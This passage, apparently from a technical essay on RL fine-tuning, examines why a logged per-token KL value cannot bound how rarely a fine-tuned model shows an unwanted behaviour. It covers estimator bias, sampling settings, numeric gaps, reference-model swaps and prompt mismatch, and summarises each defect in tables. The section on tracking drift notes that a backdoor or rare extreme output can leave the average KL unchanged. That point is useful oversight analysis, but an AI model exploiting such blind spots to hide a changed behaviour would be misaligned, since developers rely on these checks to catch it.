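The sharper bound, which adds the share of responses with log-ratios above a threshold, doesn't support the claim either. It gave a useful limit at 2 nats. At 20 nats, if the log-ratios are normally distributed, most responses exceed any threshold low enough to help, so the best limit is about 96 percent.

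**Sampling error.** Suppose the KL has a standard deviation of 16 nats between prompts, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 8 nats among responses to one prompt. The standard error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{16^2}{64} + \frac{8^2}{512}} = 2.0 \text{ nats}$$

so a rough 95 percent interval runs from 16 to 24 nats. All of it is above 13.8, and more samples would not change the conclusion. Averaging the logged values over the last 100 steps would reduce the noise but mix 100 different policies. A response that the policy writes once in 10,000 times would be missing from 95 percent of such batches, and the interval makes no allowance for it.

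The per-token k3 estimator can understate the divergence. Suppose each response has ten positions where the reference model starts a refusal half the time and the policy does so once in ten million times. The k3 values for these positions would almost always add up to 1.9 nats, while the actual divergence there is 6.9, so a logged total of 20 would mean a divergence of about 25. If the developer saved the token log-probabilities, recomputing the total with k1 on the same responses would reveal the gap of about 5 nats.

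If the software used top-p sampling but scored the full distributions, the logged KL would leave out the contribution of tokens that the sampler never picks. With 100 positions like the one in the earlier top-p example, the k3 estimate for those positions would total 0.3 nats instead of 9.9, so the actual KL would be about 30 nats rather than the logged 20.

The reported value can also overstate the divergence. Suppose the policy's log-probabilities come from the program that generates responses, which uses 8-bit numbers in most layers, and the reference model's come from the training program. Yu and colleagues measured a gap of 0.0099 nats per token between two such programs running the same weights. With a gap of that size, the log would also show "KL 0.01" for a policy identical to the reference model. The developer can tell these cases apart by running the reference model through the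 same code in place of the policy.

Suppose that the training prompts are mathematics problems and that the worrying behaviour appears in replies to harmful requests, with the replies averaging 300 tokens. The reported 0.01 nats per token describes how much the policy changed on mathematics, so multiplying it by 300 to get 3 nats and a limit of 26 percent is invalid. The KL on harmful requests could be close to zero or above 20 nats, and the log contains no evidence either way.

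Suppose a developer replaced the reference model four times, and each of the five stages ended 20 nats from its own starting point. In analyzing repeated rounds of training, Gao and colleagues assume that the square root of the KL adds up across rounds. This is true of Gaussians with fixed variance whose mean keeps moving in the same direction. Under that assumption, the final policy is (5 × √20)² = 500 nats from the original model. If each stage instead moved the mean at right angles to the others, the total would be 100 nats, and it would be lower still if the stages partly undid each other.

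The table applies each correction separately to the 20 nats.

| Reading of "KL 0.01" | Whole-response KL (nats) | Limit on a one-in-a-million behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Already a whole-response value | 0.01 | 0.16% |
| Mean per token, 2,000 tokens | 20 | None |
| With sampling error | 16 to 24 | None |
| k3 misses tokens that training almost eliminated | 25 | None |
| Top-p sampling hides changed tokens | 30 | None |
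| The whole value is a difference between two programs | Near 0 | Unknown until someone measures again |
| Five stages, each with a new reference model | 100 to 500 if the stages don't undo each other | None |
| Harmful requests instead of training prompts | Unknown | Unknown |

Correcting for length is enough to refute the claim. The other corrections matter more when the reported value is still small after being multiplied by length. To guarantee that a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model stays at or below 1 percent after fine-tuning, the whole-response KL can be at most 0.08 nats, or 0.00004 nats per token over 2,000 tokens. Yu and colleagues found a gap 20 times as large, 0.0008 nats per token, between two programs running the same weights, even with ordinary 16-bit numbers. For long responses, a developer who wants to show that a behaviour is rare will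 therefore usually do better to sample responses and look for it.

### Tracking drift within one set-up

A developer could reply that the training team uses the KL to see whether a run is moving faster than usual, not as a limit on rare behaviour. Many of the faults above matter less for that purpose. If every checkpoint is measured with the same prompts, code and fixed reference model, a constant bias doesn't hide a change.

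The evidence supports this use. Gao and colleagues, who warn against comparing methods by KL, found clean trends within each method. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) took models trained for safety with GRPO and fine-tuned them on school mathematics with a wide range of settings. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the per-token KL from the safety-trained model grew. Larger models lost less at a given KL, so a warning level chosen for one model would not suit another.

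Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar pattern within single training runs of their small image classifier. They measured the KL change at each step and compared the update with the direction that would most increase the loss on the old task. Steps with larger KL changes tended to point more in that direction.

The logged values still have to be comparable across checkpoints. If the per-token mean falls from 0.010 to 0.008 nats while the average response grows from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, the whole-response KL rises from 10 to 24 nats. Plotting response length alongside the per-token KL, or logging whole-response totals, makes this rise visible. Replacing the reference model makes earlier and later values incomparable, because they measure divergence from different models.

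A sudden rise in KL is a good reason to stop and read the policy's responses. A flat curve is much weaker evidence that behaviour hasn't changed, because a backdoor or a rare extreme response can leave the average almost the same. Teams can make the KL more useful by testing some checkpoints directly for the behaviours they care about. After several runs, they may know the KL at which refusals usually start to fail for their own model and prompts. This empirical rule applies to similar runs and can fail when the reward or the data changes.

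### Which claims survive each defect

A reported value that is too high can still support a claim that the policy stayed within a budget, while one that is too low can only support a claim that the policy exceeded it. If the error could go either way, the value supports neither claim without further information. The table assumes each defect is the only one present, because two errors in opposite directions may or may not cancel.

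| Defect | Error in the reported value | Budget claims that survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-n formula used as the exact KL | Too high, often only slightly | All limits, for best-of-n itself but not for a model trained on its outputs |
| Coefficient β read as a KL value | Either | None |
| Bits read as nats | Too high | All limits, though looser than necessary |
| Forward KL used as K | Either | None |
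| Per-token mean read as a total | Too low | That the policy exceeded a budget; limits only after conversion |
| Mean of per-response means, times mean length | Either | Limits that use the longest response length instead, with exact next-token KLs |
| Tool text or padding in the token count, with the mean multiplied by the policy's own tokens | Too low | That the policy exceeded a budget |
| k3 on whole responses | Usually too low, occasionally far too high | Limits recomputed with k1 and a suitable margin for sampling error |
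| Per-token k3 after training almost eliminated some tokens | Usually too low, occasionally far too high | Limits recomputed with the Rao-Blackwellized estimator, with the same margin |
| Too few prompts or responses | Either, and usually too low if rare responses dominate the KL | That the policy exceeded a budget, given a valid lower limit; staying within one requires an assumption about extreme log-ratios |
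| Clipped log-ratios | Too low, apart from a tiny possible error upwards | That the policy exceeded a budget |
| Top-p or altered temperature in sampling but not in scoring | Either | None until the developer samples again |
| Responses from an older copy, with k1 | Usually too low | None until the developer samples again |
| Policy and reference model scored by different programs | Usually too high | Limits probably hold, but need a check with the reference model in both roles |
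| Training prompts only | Either | Claims about the average over those prompts, or over a mix that they cover in known proportions |
| Reference model replaced during training | Usually too low | Claims about the change since the last replacement |
| Reasoning included when the claim concerns answers | Too high | All limits, though possibly far too loose to use |
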